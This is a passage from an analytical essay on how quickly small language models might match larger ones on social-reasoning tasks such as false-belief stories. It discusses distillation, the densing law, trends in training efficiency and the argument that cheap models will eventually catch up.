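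When a model learns from a larger model's outputs, its training figure does not include the computation used to train the larger model. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B partly on the outputs of larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B. Walsh and colleagues estimate that training the 70B model took 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 120 times the figure for the 1B model. Even OLMo 2 13B learned some of its mathematics from synthetic text, which usually comes from other language models.

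After training, the student no longer depends on its teacher, and one teacher can train many students. But a student can learn its teacher's mistakes, such as treating the word "thinks" as a sign of a false belief. A model may not need a large teacher to learn simple social skills. The program that generated Wang and Wang's stories could also work out the right answers, so their networks did not have to learn from a larger model.

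### How fast do models shrink?

The most optimistic trend is the "densing law", which a Tsinghua University group proposed in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) and published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. It describes the growth of capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, divided by that model's actual number of parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. According to a summary in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the group fitted the trend to 29 open models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

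That is a twelvefold improvement each year. If the same rate held for false-belief stories, a model with about 85 million parameters, which would run on a Raspberry Pi, could match OLMo 2 13B by November 2026, two years after that model's release. No published test shows a model that small doing so.

The trend looks slower when measured by price. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects estimates of AI efficiency gains. In one, better algorithms cut the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on difficult science questions by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. At that rate, a model released two years after OLMo 2 13B would need a little over a billion parameters to match it, if price is proportional to size.

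The model size needed to store knowledge may not be shrinking at all. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to facts, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured gain was less than 2 points and indistinguishable from zero, although similar-sized models did get better at reasoning. This matters for social awareness because unfamiliar stories, such as the one about the wine, require everyday knowledge as well as reasoning. But everyday facts are fewer and appear more often in text than obscure ones, so a small model may have room for them.

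The Tsinghua group also acknowledges that nobody can measure a model's capability absolutely, so density depends on the chosen tests. Sarangi and Salam's small model, for example, would seem to have become far denser if it were measured only on a test it had trained on, although its scores on other tests barely changed.

### Is training getting cheaper too?

A smaller model does not always take less computing to train. Qwen3 8B, for example, took almost four times as much arithmetic as the larger OLMo 2 13B. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the standard estimate of progress in training, found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. The data were compatible with halving times from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

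Training a model as good as OLMo 2 13B on one RTX 4090 within a year would require a 175-fold reduction in the computing needed, or about seven and a half halvings. This would take just over five years from late 2024 at the central estimate, and three to nine years across the full range. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar also grows about 1.5-fold a year, which would shorten the central estimate to under four years for a card of the same price. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to control advanced AI, cites a wider range of estimates for the reduction in required computing, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

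The main dispute is whether small training runs have benefited as much as large ones. Ho and colleagues estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient over those 11 years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that figure by removing well-known improvements from small networks. Together, these improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. They estimated that other improvements contributed less than another factor of ten, for a total of under 100. At that rate, the computing needed for small runs halved at most once every 20 months.

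Most of the larger gain came from switching to transformers, the kind of network that almost all language models now use. An older kind, the LSTM, needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues had found little sign of this effect in their historical data. The newer experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for large models are extrapolations. Their figures for small networks, which are the relevant ones for someone training a Sally-Anne network at home, were measured directly.

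*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that past progress favoured large runs but suggests that this could change if computing power became scarce for a long time. Researchers might then find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

More recent data show large efficiency gains at modest levels of ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Among major developers, the computing needed to train a model that gets a low score on a broad exam fell 50-fold in about two years, to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 could perform in a year. With small developers included, the drop was almost 8,000-fold. But for the best models, the amount of computing explained 80% to 90% of performance.

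Some of that 50-fold drop may have come from distillation. Mertens and colleagues calculated each model's training cost from its own parameters and tokens, which leaves out the computing used to train any teacher model. They mention teacher models as one possible reason some developers are so efficient. A small developer who could not use a larger model's outputs might therefore need much more computing than these figures suggest.

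### Will cheap models catch up with expensive ones?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on a small fixed budget will eventually perform almost as well as the best. Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and this formula for how it falls as training FLOP, *C*, increases:

loss = 1,070 / C^0.155 + 1.7

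The 1.7 is the loss from the part of text that no model can predict. Each further increase in computing reduces the rest of the loss by less. The paper compares two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Better hardware and algorithms make each dollar go 3.9 times further every year for both. One developer never spends more than $1,000, while the other also multiplies spending by about 3.6 every year. The figures in the table are calculated from these assumptions.

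| Years since the start | Loss on a fixed $1,000 | Loss with growing spending | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years. After ten years, it has shrunk by more than half, even though the larger developer is spending about 340,000 times as much. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, concludes that users will find it increasingly hard to tell cheap and expensive models apart.

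The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that the gap in exam scores between the best available models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens was closing quickly. When they instead compared models of similar size with the best available, the gap was constant or growing.

Two models with almost the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little text depends on working out who holds a false belief. A model could do badly on all such text with little effect on its loss. The paper makes this point about arithmetic, and says its argument may fail when models learn from trial and error or synthetic data rather than a fixed collection of human text.

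The argument also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. The research on small training runs casts doubt on this, and companies can keep their best methods secret. In a follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the same group (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) replies that the gap would still close in the long run as long as some progress is shared, but accepts that this could take a long time.

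Their own objection is more serious, because it shows that the conclusion depends on what one measures. If a score has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, models trained with less computing power always catch up eventually. If it has no maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap usually persists. Halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training, but roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete before making a mistake. A developer with enough computing power for the extra training therefore stays ahead. Chess shows both results, since a cheap phone can now beat any human player but would still lose to a stronger program.

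Most tests of social awareness have a maximum score. A model gets a perfect score on the Sally-Anne task if it always predicts correctly where Sally will look, so cheap models should eventually match expensive ones. But success in negotiating and bluffing depends on the opponent. A model trained for $1,000 might understand people as well as its user needs and still lose to a model trained with far more computing power.
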